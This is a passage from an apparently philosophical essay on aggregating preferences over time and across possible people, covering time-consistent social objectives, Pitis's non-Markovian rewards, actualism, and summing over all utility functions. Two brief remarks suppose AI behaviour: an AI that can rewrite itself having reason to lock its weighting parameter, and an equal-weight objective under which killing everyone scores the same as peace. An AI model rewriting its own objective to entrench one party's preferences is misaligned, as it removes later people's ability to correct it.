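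The problem also arises when utilities are combined in ways other than adding them up. Jackson and Yariv consider groups whose members consume the same stream of goods and have constant discount factors that differ from person to person. They prove that if a collective utility function respects unanimous preferences and is time consistent in their sense, it must follow one person's preferences alone. They also asked people in a laboratory to choose on behalf of others with different discount factors. About three quarters showed the couple's bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent.

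Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, studies groups whose members can each have their own stream of goods. He shows that an aggregate that respects the Pareto principle can be time consistent and also ignore the past only if each person's utility is a sum over periods and the aggregate is a weighted sum of those utilities. If postponing two options equally must never change which is better, everyone must also have the same constant discount rate. Real people are unlikely to meet these conditions, which also exclude some ideas of fairness. As Hayashi explains, someone who wants to equalise people's lifetime utilities can't ignore who has already done well.

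#### Letting the weights change

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that the impossibility comes from combining two separate requirements, time consistency and time invariance, which are both part of Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency. Time consistency means that if a plan is best today, the rest of it will still be best tomorrow. Time invariance means that the group ranks possible futures the same way at every date, whatever has already happened.

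If we give up time invariance, a weighted sum can be consistent without a dictator. Each person's weight must shrink in proportion to their own discount factor, βᵢ:

wᵢ(t) ∝ wᵢ(0) × βᵢᵗ

Constantine and Patience start with equal weights, so a day later these are 0.5 and 0.8. Taking the 10 units that day is worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13, and waiting is worth 15 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 13.35. These are the same totals as the day before, so the couple keep to their plan. In effect, the objective gives each person a fixed weight and counts their utility over the whole period since the start.

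This also explains why U′ is inconsistent. A consistent objective can change people's relative weights only to match the discounting already in their preferences. U′ raises a person's weight from 0 to 1 at birth and returns it to 0 at death, regardless of their preferences.

In some cases time invariance looks unfair. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at sixty. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a time-invariant planner ignores the past and divides what is left equally, taking money from Bertha to give to Ada. A time-consistent planner leaves Bertha's savings alone, as most people probably would.

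#### Generations that replace one another

Millner and Heal also consider a country whose newly discovered oil will last for generations. A planner who adds up the lifetime utilities of everyone born at any date, with a fixed weight for each person, will be time consistent. But the living would have to set aside their own opinions about how much future people matter. Millner and Heal think each generation is more likely to decide according to its own degree of altruism, though they offer this as a prediction and not a defence. If they are right, politics already roughly follows the decision-time rule.

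At each date, their sum includes living and future people but not the dead. Omitting the dead makes no difference on the welfare reading, but it can bring the inconsistency back on the preference reading. Suppose that keeping the meadow wild is worth 6 each to Ann and Ben instead of 3. The sum then favours X by 12 to 10 while they are alive, but Y by 8 to 0 after they die. To stay consistent, a preference utilitarian must either keep counting the dead or never count preferences about what happens after death.

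### Objectives that remember the past

Pitis (2023) proves a similar impossibility for AI systems in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. Designers often give such a system a Markovian reward, which depends only on the system's present situation and action. Pitis describes an agent that can work or play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9.

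| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The next day it faces the same table and puts off work again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis shows that this problem extends beyond the example. If discount factors can differ, no aggregate with Markovian rewards can simultaneously obey the axioms of expected utility, be time consistent, be indifferent whenever every objective is indifferent, and give every objective some influence. The solution is again to multiply each objective's weight by its discount factor at every step. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while starting work is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70,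 so the agent starts work. It needs to remember only one extra number for each objective.

But an agent of this kind carries out the wishes of whoever made the first decision, which was also the objection to U″. Pitis argues that a generation shouldn't be bound by its ancestors' preferences, and looks for a compromise. One option is to let each decision maker commit the agent for a limited number of steps. Playing once and then working for thirty days is worth more than working forever, whatever happens afterwards, so the first decision maker gives up little.

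Pitis prefers a gradual version called historical discounting:

new weight = η × (old weight, adjusted for discounting) + (1 − η) × (weight under present preferences)

The number η lies between 0 and 1. When η is 1, the first decision maker controls everything, and when it is 0, each decision maker ignores the earlier ones. Pitis applies the rule to an agent whose tastes change over the first ten steps, until it values play only as an occasional treat.

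| η | What the agent does | Value to the first decision maker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.95 | plays once, works for 23 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.163 |
| 1 | plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

With η at 0.95, the first decision maker still gets almost 99% of the best possible value, and later ones get their occasional play.

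The compromise sacrifices little here because the first decision maker hardly cares about the distant future. Ann and Ben, by contrast, want the meadow kept wild for ever. Suppose they die on the day that Fay and Gus are born, nobody discounts the future, and η is 0.9 per year. After t years, Ann and Ben each have a weight of 0.9ᵗ, and Fay and Gus each have a weight of 1 − 0.9ᵗ. The first pair's preference for X contributes 4 × 0.9ᵗ and the second pair's preference for Y contributes 8 × (1 − 0.9ᵗ), which is larger after about four years. If the date for converting the meadow is later than that, the AI converts it. So while only Ann and Ben are alive, an AI that can rewrite itself still has a reason to set η to 1.

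## Counting only actual people, and the case for merely possible ones

The decision-time rule gave Fay and Gus no weight before their birth, although they were sure to be born whichever plan the AI followed. Quine's milder restriction counts everyone who will ever in fact exist, and nobody else. He held this view because he refused, for reasons outside ethics, to talk as if there were possible people who never become actual. Gustafsson lists Mary Anne Warren, Josh Parsons, Elizabeth Harman and Daniel Cohen among the philosophers who defend much the same restriction. As a sum, it is

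A(h) = Σ uᵢ(h), over everyone who exists at some time in the history that in fact comes about

The outcome-population rule gives each history its own list of people, while A uses the actual history's list to judge every alternative. Under A, someone who exists only in an alternative never counts, and someone who exists in the actual history but not in an alternative adds nothing to that alternative's total.

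The restriction to actual people appeals to those who think it wrong to create a child who is sure to be miserable, but permissible not to create one who is sure to be happy. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the procreation asymmetry. The total rule doesn't fit it, because the total is lower if a happy child isn't created. Cohen (2019) argues in *An Actualist Explanation of the Procreation Asymmetry* that the restriction explains both judgements. If a couple create a miserable child, an actual person is worse off for it, whereas if they don't create a happy one, no actual person has missed out.

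It is less clear how many people share the asymmetry. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025), in *The Parent Trap*, mention an experiment by Dean Spears in which most participants reported intuitions against it, though the philosopher Jonas Aaron disputes that the design was a proper test.

### Choices that justify or condemn themselves

Counting only actual people goes wrong in the case of Mara and Tom. The utilities are the same as before (6 for Clara, 8 for Dan, and 24, 25 or 26 for Ruth, Mara, Tom and Leo together), but the totals now depend on what the couple will in fact do.

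| What they in fact do | Who counts besides the four | Trying now | Waiting | No child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try now | Clara | 30 | 25 | 26 |
| Wait | Dan | 24 | 33 | 26 |
| Have no child | nobody | 24 | 25 | 26 |

In every row, the option they take has the highest total, so whatever they do is right and both alternatives are wrong. Philosophers call it normative variance when the rightness of an act depends on whether we perform it.

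The same thing can happen when far more is at stake. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, imagines that the Earth will be vaporised next year, killing everyone painlessly, unless everyone now alive endures a period of suffering slightly worse for them than that death. If they endure it, humanity will continue for a thousand generations, with mostly good lives. Under Quine's restriction, the later generations are actual if the living accept the suffering, and their welfare easily outweighs it. But if the living refuse, those generations never exist, so refusing was best for everyone who counts.

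Spencer, in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, thinks this kind of dependence is correct for happy children. Parents of a happy child can be glad they had the child, while a couple who had no child have no reason to regret that. But a couple who want advice must know what they will do before they can work out what they should do, which Krister Bykvist considers a serious defect in a guide to action.

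Caspar Hare's *Voices From Another World* (2007) discusses choices between creating miserable lives when only actual people count. Suppose you must create either Alice or Bob, each with a utility of −5. If you create Alice, only she counts, and you should have created Bob because that would have been better for her. If you create Bob, you should have created Alice for the same reason. You are what Hare calls "weakly fated to do what you ought not to do", because you know in advance that whichever option you choose will be wrong and the other will have been right.

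Caspar Hare distinguished two versions of the restriction. Under strong actualism, the version we have used so far, we judge all the options by how they affect the people who actually exist. Under weak actualism, we judge each option by how it affects the people who would exist if we chose it. For Mara and Tom, this means testing each option against its own row of the table. All three pass, so the couple may choose any of them, regardless of which one they actually choose.

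Weak actualism does better than strong actualism when a couple must choose between creating a miserable child and creating nobody. On strong actualism, if they create nobody, the miserable child never counts, so creating the child would have been permissible too. On weak actualism, creating the child is wrong whether or not they do it. But if the only options are creating Alice with a welfare of −5 and creating Bob with a welfare of −10, weak actualism makes both wrong and gives no reason to prefer creating Alice. Strong actualism does even worse here, because it implies that anyone who creates Alice should have created Bob instead.

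Spencer combines the two tests. If some options are best both for the people who actually exist and for the people who would exist if we chose them, only those options are permissible. If no option passes both, then on one version of the view, we should minimise regret. The regret of an option is how much better we could have done for the people who would exist if we chose it. Creating Alice has a regret of 5 and creating Bob has a regret of 10, so we should create Alice.

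Campbell and Kaczmarek show that all these versions can still require someone to have a happy child. In their example, Wilma would be happier with a child, but she has a genetic disease that would make any child of hers miserable. A cure exists, but it would require a great sacrifice from her.

| Option | Wilma | Her child, Pebbles |
|---|---|---|
| Stay childless | 10 | does not exist |
| Conceive without the cure | 12 | −1 |
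| Take the cure, then conceive | 2 | 10 |

If Wilma stays childless, only she counts, and she would have been better off conceiving without the cure. If she conceives without the cure, Pebbles counts too, and taking the cure would have given a total of 12 instead of 11. Under actualism, then, only taking the cure is right, although it is by far the worst option for Wilma. The total rule has the same result, but people adopted actualism partly to leave someone like Wilma free to have no child.

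Cohen also suggests that, since we don't know what we will do, we should choose the act we can expect to be least wrong by the standards of the world it leads to. He notes that this recommends the same acts as Michael McDermott's rule, which minimises harm. A person is harmed by the amount they fall short of the best they could have had under any option. Staying childless harms Wilma by 2, conceiving without the cure harms Pebbles by 11, and taking the cure harms Wilma by 10, so Wilma may stay childless. But on McDermott's rule, as on antifrustrationism, a new life can only count against an option.

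### Two choices in a row

Gustafsson's objection is different and doesn't depend on finding normative variance strange in itself. In his cases you make two choices, and you can't commit yourself in advance to the second, but when you make the first you know what you would later choose. A dash in the table means that Bob never exists.

| Choices | Alice, Case One | Bob, Case One | Alice, Case Two | Bob, Case Two |
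|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3 | – | 2 | – |
| Continue, then go left | 2 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Continue, then go right | 4 | 1 | 3 | – |

To use backward induction, we work out the last choice first and treat the answer as a fact when making the earlier one. Suppose that in Case One you will in fact stop, and that you would go left if you continued. Strong actualism then gives these verdicts:

1. If you continued, Bob would exist whether you went left or right, so both he and Alice would count. Left has a total of 7 and right has 5, so you should go left.
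2. Continuing therefore leads to 2 for Alice, while stopping leads to 3.
3. Because you will in fact stop, only Alice counts at the first choice. She does better if you stop, so you should stop.

Yet Alice could have had 4 if you had continued and gone right. She is the only person whose interests count, and following the rule has left her worse off than she could have been.

Case Two avoids the objection that Bob would have existed and counted too if you had gone right. If you continued, you would go left and Bob would exist, so he counts at the second choice, and left beats right by 8 to 3. Continuing would therefore leave Alice with 1, so under the rule you should stop and give her 2. You end up with a world that contains only Alice at 2, when continuing and going right would have produced one that contains only Alice at 3. Averaging utilities instead of adding them gives the same result.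 The ordinary total rule avoids the problem because under it you should continue and then go left in both cases.

A defender could point out that strong actualism also approves of continuing if that is what you will in fact do. Bob then counts from the start, and in Case One continuing beats stopping by 7 to 3. But this doesn't help someone who is about to stop, because under strong actualism that person is already doing the right thing.

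Another possible way to avoid the problem is to change how we treat our own future choices. Backward induction takes account of what you would do later. Possibilists consider what you could do instead, so they say you should find the best complete plan available and take its first step, even if you know you won't follow the rest.

In Case One you will in fact stop, so only Alice counts at the first choice. The best plan for her is to continue and go right, so a possibilist says you should continue. But if you reached the second choice, Bob would count too, and you should go left. Following both instructions gives Alice 2, which is worse for her than the 3 she gets if you stop.

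Possibilism does deal with Case Two, at least to the extent that its instructions no longer lead to a worse world with the same people in it. Gustafsson therefore adds a third case with three choices:

- Stop at the first choice: Alice exists alone at 1.
- Stop at the second: Alice has 2 and Bob has −8.
- Go left at the third: both have −2.
- Go right at the third: Alice exists alone at −1.

You will in fact stop at the first choice, so only Alice counts there. The best plan for her gives her 2, so you should continue. If you reached the second choice, you would continue again and then go left, so Bob would exist and count. The best remaining plan is to continue and go right, since its total is −1 and the others are −6 and −4. Each instruction follows from the rule, but following both leads to Alice alone at −1 instead of Alice alone at 1.

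These cases give us a reason to take Bob into account before we know whether he will exist. They don't extend to Eli, the child Mara would have had with a man she never met, because none of the available choices would bring him into existence.

### R. M. Hare's golden rule

The arguments so far count against leaving possible people out. A direct argument for including them comes from another philosopher named Hare. R. M. Hare (1975), in *Abortion and the Golden Rule*, bases it on universalisability, the principle that a moral judgement about one case commits us to the same judgement about every case that is like it in all general respects. The argument has three steps, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* sets out:

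1. I am glad that I exist, so I endorse my parents' bringing me into existence, other things being equal.
2. I must make the same judgement about all relevantly similar cases.
3. I must therefore endorse bringing other people like me into existence, other things being equal.

Hare drew practical conclusions from this about abortion, IVF and population policy, though he didn't think they were very radical. In one of his examples, a couple must decide whether to continue a pregnancy that will probably lead to a severely disabled child. If they end it, they will have a different child later. Davies (1984), in *The Conception of Possible People*, names the children Carol and Andrew and supposes that Carol has a 95% chance of being born if the pregnancy continues, and Andrew an 80% chance if it doesn't. Suppose Carol's life would have a utility of 2 and Andrew's 8. Their expected utilities are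 1.9 and 6.4, so the couple should have Andrew.

One can resist the first step, because I may be glad that the world contains a life like mine without thinking it important that I am the one living it. In that case, the argument supports creating more such lives but gives no particular possible person a claim to one. Hare supposed that someone like Jane Doe is glad that she exists rather than an equally fortunate person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether we can expect her to have this attitude. An actualist can also resist the second step by saying that my case differs from Andrew's, because I exist and am glad of it, while Andrew is never glad of anything if he never exists.

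A further objection is that nobody can harm a person who never exists. Hare agreed that Andrew would not be there to suffer harm, but argued that if existing would have been good for him, "surely it was a harm to him not to exist." Davies finds this metaphysically extravagant and also unnecessary, because we can compare two situations, each containing one child, and judge each by the interests of the people in it. With the numbers above, this gives the same 1.9 and 6.4 without attributing a loss to a child who never exists.

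Davies's own view preserves the asymmetry. If we conceive a child whose life is so bad that dying would be in the child's interests, we act against an interest the child comes to have, but if we don't conceive a happy child, we act against no one's interests. Davies therefore treats creating a happy child as morally neutral in itself.

Hare's argument gives weight to people we could create who would be glad to exist. A parallel argument, starting from someone who wishes they had never been born, would count against creating miserable people. Neither argument gives Eli any influence over Mara and Tom's choice, because if being denied existence harms him, it harms him equally in all three histories open to them. By imagining myself in his place, I might learn what to endorse in a situation where he could exist, but he couldn't exist in theirs.

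### Persson's argument and Caspar Hare's alternative

In *Inclusive Ethics* (2017), Ingmar Persson argues that never existing is worse for a possible being than having a good life. He relies on two premises that he considers incontestable. The first is that nothing is intrinsically good or bad for a being who never exists. The second is that it is worse for a being to have nothing good or bad than to have a life that is good overall.

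Bykvist and Campbell, in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, reply that the premises are quite contestable and that the argument as stated is invalid. They rewrite it to make it valid, but say it still confuses having a neutral value with having no value. An object at zero degrees has a temperature, which we can compare with ten degrees, whereas the number seven has no temperature and so is neither colder nor warmer than anything. To show that non-existence is worse for Andrew than a good life, Persson needs it to have a value of zero for him, but it could be neither good nor bad for him because it has no value for him.

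Bykvist and Campbell also deny that there is anyone for whom non-existence could be worse. Persson infers that there are merely possible beings from the obvious truth that new beings might begin to exist. But although the pope might have two children, it doesn't follow that there are already, in some sense, two possible children of the pope. Bykvist and Campbell also doubt that a merely possible being, even if there were one, could turn out to be identical to a flesh-and-blood child, since it would have no body or location. If the two are not identical, what is bad for the possible being need not be bad for the child.

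Persson's best analogy is an infant born without the capacity for consciousness. Nothing is good or bad for this infant, he says, yet a good conscious life would have been better for it. Bykvist and Campbell answer that the infant, unlike a merely possible person, is at least a living animal. They add that if we are essentially conscious beings, giving the infant a working brain would create a new person instead of benefiting the infant.

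Persson also argues that without his conclusion we would have no reason to create good lives. If the reason for having Andrew is that he would benefit, we seem to lose that reason when we decide not to have him, because he then no longer counts. Bykvist and Campbell reply that this is a problem only for actualists. We can say instead that if an action would lead to someone having a good life, that fact is a reason to do it. The fact holds whether or not we act on it, and it doesn't require Andrew to exist in any sense beforehand.

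This seems the better way to include contingent people. It lets us count what Andrew's life would be like without claiming that he loses anything if he is never born. Persson's argument would be broader, since it applies to every merely possible being, but it wouldn't give Eli any influence either.

Caspar Hare gives a different argument for counting some possible people. He claims that sometimes what matters is how things would have gone for whoever would have been in your position, even if that person never exists. Mara and Tom might decide to wait because their child would then be better off, although "their child" refers to Clara in one history and Dan in the other.

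In his later book, *The Limits of Kindness* (2013), he tries to derive this kind of concern from ordinary benevolence, using a series of worlds that starts with one child and ends with another. At each step the child changes slightly and becomes slightly better off. A benevolent parent should prefer each world to the one before it and so, by transitivity, should prefer the last to the first. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that such weak premises can support such a strong conclusion. If the first and last children are different people, one can ask whether every step benefits the same child.

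The argument also requires a one-to-one match between the people in the two worlds. It supports preferring Dan at 8 to Clara at 6, but it doesn't show whether having either of them is better than having no child.

### Counting only people who exist whatever we do

One middle position counts only people whose existence doesn't depend on the choice. Cohen notes that Peter Singer named this the prior existence view, in contrast to the total view. Narveson (1967) finds support for it in classical utilitarianism, which he reads as saying that everyone should be as happy as possible. This means that if a person exists, they should be as happy as possible. It doesn't follow that we should create as many happy people as possible.

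The difference matters for farm animals as well as children. In *Taking Life*, Singer (2011) quotes the Victorian essayist Leslie Stephen, who claimed that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, since without it there would be no pigs. On the total view, the good lives of farmed pigs would count in favour of farming them, but on the prior existence view they would not, because those pigs exist only if people want to eat them.

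For Mara and Tom, the view gives totals of 24, 25 and 26, so they should have no child. These totals are the same whatever they end up doing, so the view avoids normative variance. But a miserable child is as contingent as a happy one, so neither counts. The view also can't rank Arrhenius's excellent future above his hellish one, since nobody born in either future exists in both. The existence of almost everyone in the distant future depends on what we do, so the view comes close to counting only the living.

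This view also fails Gustafsson's Case One. At the first choice, only Alice exists whatever you do, so only she counts. At the second, Bob exists either way and counts too, so you would go left and leave Alice with 2. On this view, you should therefore stop at the first choice and give her 3, although she could have had 4. The view passes Case Two, because Bob's existence still depends on the second choice, so he doesn't count there.

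### Giving contingent people a fraction of full weight

We could instead give contingent people a weight f between 0 and 1. McMahan's *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist* offers some support for such a compromise. He argues that denying any reason to create good lives requires an ad hoc claim about how the good and bad parts of a life have value. The claim that harming is worse than failing to benefit is more plausible, but it supports only a weaker asymmetry, on which there is still some reason to create lives worth living.

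If we weight the welfare of merely possible people by a fraction f, Mara and Tom's totals are 24 + 6f for trying now, 25 + 8f for waiting and 26 for having no child. They should wait if f is above one eighth and stay childless if it is below. We can't tell from the idea of a compromise alone which side of one eighth to choose. Applying the fraction to bad lives also makes creating them easier to justify. If f is 0.1, creating someone with a welfare of −50 lowers the total by only 5, so a gain of 6 to an existing person would justify it. We could avoid this by counting bad lives in full and reducing only the weight of good ones.

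Deciding who is contingent separately for each pair of options creates a deeper problem. In one example, three worlds differ only in Alice's life. She doesn't exist in world 1, has a utility of 1 in world 2 and 10 in world 3. Her future parents can trade one world for another before she is conceived, and f is 0.1.

| Trade | Alice's weight | Value of the trade |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 to world 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
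| World 2 to world 3 | 1, since she exists in both | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| World 3 to world 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 × 10 = −1 |

The parents would make the first trade for nothing, give up 8 units of their own utility for the second, and accept 2 units in return for the third. They are then back in world 1 and 6 units worse off. In general, if Alice's utility is a in world 2 and b in world 3, the values of the three trades add up to

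fa + (b − a) − fb = (1 − f)(b − a)

This is positive whenever f is below 1 and b is greater than a. Raising the fraction reduces the possible loss, but only full weight removes it. Giving Alice no weight when she is contingent makes the loss largest.

Parents who look ahead can avoid the circle. If they see from the start that all three worlds are available, Alice is contingent in every comparison and always gets a weight of 0.1. Moving from world 2 to world 3 is then worth 0.9 instead of 9, and the three values add up to zero. A strong actualist can also stop at world 3, because if the parents refuse the last trade, Alice will exist and count in full.

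But looking at all the options together makes the ranking depend on which options remain open. Suppose the parents are worse off by 5 in world 3 than in world 2. While world 1 is still possible, world 2 is worth 0.1 and world 3 is worth 1 − 5 = −4, so the parents plan on world 2. Once Alice is sure to exist, she has full weight, so world 2 is worth 1 and world 3 is worth 5. The parents then switch to world 3, although they have learned nothing new. If they foresee the switch, they will choose not to have Alice, because when they make that choice, world 1 is worth 0 to them and world 3 is worth −4.

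A critical level also reduces the credit for creating a good life, but it doesn't cause these reversals. It subtracts the same amount from Alice's utility in worlds 2 and 3, so the difference between the two worlds is 9 whether or not world 1 is still possible.

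## Giving every logically possible utility function equal weight

None of the arguments for counting possible people gave Eli any influence over Mara and Tom's choice. If we listed utility functions instead of people, as in Wei Dai's question, we would include Eli's preferences along with all the others and give each the same weight.

Such a list has attractive properties. Births and deaths don't change it, so a plan that ranks best now won't rank lower later just because the population has changed, as it can under the decision-time rule. Creating contented people adds nothing to the sum. Dr. Evil gains nothing by making a trillion copies of himself, because their utility function is already on the list and is counted only once.

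But the objective avoids these problems only because it ranks all histories equally. RobinZ, a commenter on the post, pointed out that every utility function has a counterpart with the opposite preferences, so they cancel out when summed. Wei Dai agreed and explained that the question had been rhetorical, meant to show that Hanson's suggestion of counting everyone who could exist was incomplete.

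### Proving the tie

RobinZ didn't give a proof, so we have to derive one from the definitions. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and, for now, finitely many utility functions on the list. If w(u) is the weight of u, the total for an outcome x is

W(x) = Σ w(u) u(x), over every u on the list

Suppose that whenever a utility function u is on the list, its opposite −u is also there with the same weight. Together they contribute w(u)u(x) − w(u)u(x) = 0 for every outcome x. The only function that is its own opposite is the zero function, which contributes nothing, so the total is zero for every outcome.

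A 0–1 scale has no negative utilities, but reversing someone's preferences turns u into 1 − u. Together, u and 1 − u add w(u) to every outcome, so the outcomes still tie, with a total above zero.

Pairing opposites doesn't work on every scale. On Sen's, where each person's utilities add up to 1, Ann's (1, 0, 0, 0) and its reverse (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓) add up to (1, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which puts outcome 1 ahead. We can still derive a tie if the weights treat all relabellings of the outcomes alike:

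1. Take any two outcomes, a and b. For each u, let u′ be the function that swaps them, so that u′(a) = u(b) and u′(b) = u(a), and that agrees with u about everything else.
2. Suppose that u′ is on the list whenever u is, and has the same weight.
3. Each term w(u)u(a) in the total for a is then equal to w(u′)u′(b), which is a term in the total for b.
4. This matches every term in one total with exactly one term in the other, so the totals are equal.

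On Sen's scale, for example, a list that includes Ann's function must also include (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The four functions sum to 1 at every outcome.

With three outcomes, there are six ways to rank them without ties. We can score each person's best outcome 1, the middle one ½ and the worst 0.

| Ranking, best first | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | ½ |
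| B, A, C | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| C, A, B | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Changing how we add up the utilities doesn't help. Every column contains two 1s, two halves and two 0s, so any rule that depends only on the distribution of utilities within an outcome must rank A, B and C equally. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to gains for the worse off, might add up the square roots of the utilities, which gives 3.41 in each column. An egalitarian will find all three equally unequal, and someone who cares only about the worst off will find them at 0 in each.

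Lotteries are an exception. If we pick A, B or C at random with equal chances, each of the six rankings has an expected utility of ½. A prioritarian who takes square roots of expected utilities will score this lottery at 6 × √0.5 = 4.24, compared with 3.41 for any single outcome. Equal weights would then imply that we should choose the future at random. But this prioritarian has to reject the independence axiom, which implies that a lottery over equally good outcomes is exactly as good as each of them. The plain sum obeys the axiom and gives the lottery a total of 3. If the prioritarian takes square roots only after the lottery is resolved, its expected score is 3.41, the same as for each outcome.

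#### Related results about voting and search

Xia (2022), in *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, discusses a similar result that is well known in voting theory. Suppose two voters rank two options in opposite ways, and a voting rule picks option 1. If we swap the names of the options, a rule that treats options alike must now pick option 2. But the swap only exchanges the two voters' ballots, so a rule that treats voters alike must still pick option 1. So no rule can treat voters alike, treat options alike and always choose a single winner. Common ways of breaking ties give up one of the first two requirements, either by ordering the options in advance or by following a designated voter.

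The No Free Lunch theorems are a related family of results in computer science. They concern search algorithms, which try one input after another to find one with a high value. Averaged over all the functions that could assign those values, every algorithm performs equally well. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), even an algorithm that moves downhill in search of a maximum beats a hill-climbing algorithm on as many functions as it loses. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, states that for a finite set of functions, all algorithms have the same average performance if and only if the set contains every relabelling of each of its functions and all the functions are equally likely.

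This symmetry is easy to break. Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, started with a set of test functions that satisfied the condition, then added and subtracted them to make two new sets. The original set favoured no algorithm, but the new sets produced stable differences in the algorithms' rankings.

### What "equal" means for an infinite list

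Utilities can be any real numbers, so there are infinitely many utility functions even with three outcomes. Suppose we want to divide a total weight of 1 equally among them. If we group the functions by the utility they give to A, using intervals of length 1, equal treatment seems to require that each interval get the same share. But infinitely many equal shares add up to more than 1 if each is positive and to 0 if each is zero, so no uniform probability distribution exists over an unbounded range.

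A 0–1 scale removes this obstacle when the number of outcomes is finite, but we still have to choose what to count as equal weighting. Among people who like A best and C least, B can have any utility from 0 to 1. If we spread these people evenly according to B's utility, its average is ½, but if we spread them evenly according to the square of B's utility, its average is ⅔. Either could pass for equal weighting, and the choice doesn't affect the tie as long as we make it the same way for all six rankings.

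When infinitely many functions each have the same positive weight, the result can depend on the order in which we add them. Suppose a list includes each function's opposite, and the functions on it give A utilities of 1, −1, ½, −½, ⅓, −⅓ and so on, while all of them give B a utility of 0.

| Order of adding | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| one positive, then one negative | 0 | 0 |
| two positives, then one negative | 0.69 | 0 |
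| one positive, then two negatives | −0.69 | 0 |

A ties with B, beats it or loses to it depending on the row, although every row uses the same functions and weights. The order of the terms is guaranteed not to affect a sum only if the sum converges absolutely, meaning that it would still be finite without the minus signs. Here, removing them gives 1 + 1 + ½ + ½ + ⅓ + ⅓ and so on, which grows without limit. We could insist on adding each function together with its opposite, but then the tie would result from our choice of procedure.

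Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, runs into the same difficulties when summing over all theoretically possible utility functions. There are uncountably many of these, too many for even an infinite list. A sum over an uncountable set can converge only if all but countably many of its terms are zero, so the functions can't all have the same positive weight. Oesterheld uses unequal weights, but notes that even then his full sum over individuals and times can diverge, and that its value generally depends on the order of summation.

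Harsanyi's approach doesn't supply the missing measure either. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, extend his theorem to infinite populations. They show that if an aggregate ranking is indifferent between two options whenever every person is, it must be a linear function of people's utilities. They obtain a sum only for finite populations, and with stronger versions of the Pareto principle. For infinite populations, somebody still has to choose the linear function.

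### Letting existing people break the tie

Hanson replied to RobinZ that the tie makes equal weighting "impotent", not wrong. To break the tie, he would create the creatures that existing creatures want to exist, and then satisfy the new creatures' preferences too.

Suppose Mara is the only person alive and ranks outcome A above B and B above C. If we give her ranking a little extra weight, e, the totals become 3 + e for A, 3 + e/2 for B and 3 for C. The overall ranking is then the same as Mara's, however small e is. With several people alive, the extra weights on their functions would likewise determine the whole ranking, and the other functions would have no effect.

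Breaking the tie in this way therefore amounts to using the decision-time rule, and brings back its time inconsistency. Without a tie-breaker, though, an AI that followed the objective could do anything, because killing everyone would have the same total as leaving them in peace.

### Leaving out minds that couldn't exist

Another commenter thought that present people's preferences should count for more because we can only guess what possible people would want. The table of six rankings shows that ignorance can give present people more influence without any change to the weights. If we know nothing about Eli and think he is equally likely to have any of the six rankings, his expected utility is ½ for each outcome, so he has no influence on the decision even at full weight. He tipped the decision in the earlier example only because we assumed he would have wanted more music.

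We do know that Eli would have been human, and humans rarely want to be in pain. This suggests limiting the list to minds that could physically exist. But if "could" covers any mind that the laws of physics would allow someone to build, the limit may change very little. A machine that pursues one goal usually needs only a small modification to pursue the opposite, so most functions would stay on the list along with their opposites.

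If the list includes only minds that evolution could plausibly produce, it will be lopsided, since animals that seek out injury leave few descendants. Suppose evolution could produce only the first three rankings in the table. A would then total 2.5, B 1.5 and C 0.5. Of the 63 ways to choose one or more of the six rankings, only nine leave A, B and C still tied. Igel and Toussaint report a similar result for search problems, where sets that include every relabelling of their members are a negligible fraction of all possible sets, and the problems people face in practice are unlikely to form such a set.

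The result depends on which minds we count as possible, so people who disagree about that would also reach different conclusions about what to do. For example, if we decide that evolution couldn't produce the ranking A, C, B but could produce B, C, A, then B wins with 2.5.

In a comment on Wei Dai's post, Hanson warned that drawing any boundary may be a slippery slope. People who ignore possible creatures might go on to ignore future creatures, then animals, and eventually everyone but themselves and their friends. He asked what principle could justify leaving out any possible creature.

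The tie suggests a reason to leave out possible functions, or to weight them unequally, that doesn't apply to animals or future people. If Mara ranks A first, B second and C third, the other five functions in the table have totals of 2 for A, 2.5 for B and 3 for C, which reverses her ranking. Equally weighted possible functions always cancel the preferences of whoever exists in this way. Counting animals gives their interests some influence on the result, but counting every possible function equally removes everyone's influence, including that of the creatures Hanson wanted to protect.

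### Giving up equal weights

We can work out what unequal weights must do to produce a ranking. If we group each function with its opposite, the total becomes

W(x) = Σ (w(u) − w(−u)) u(x), counting each pair once

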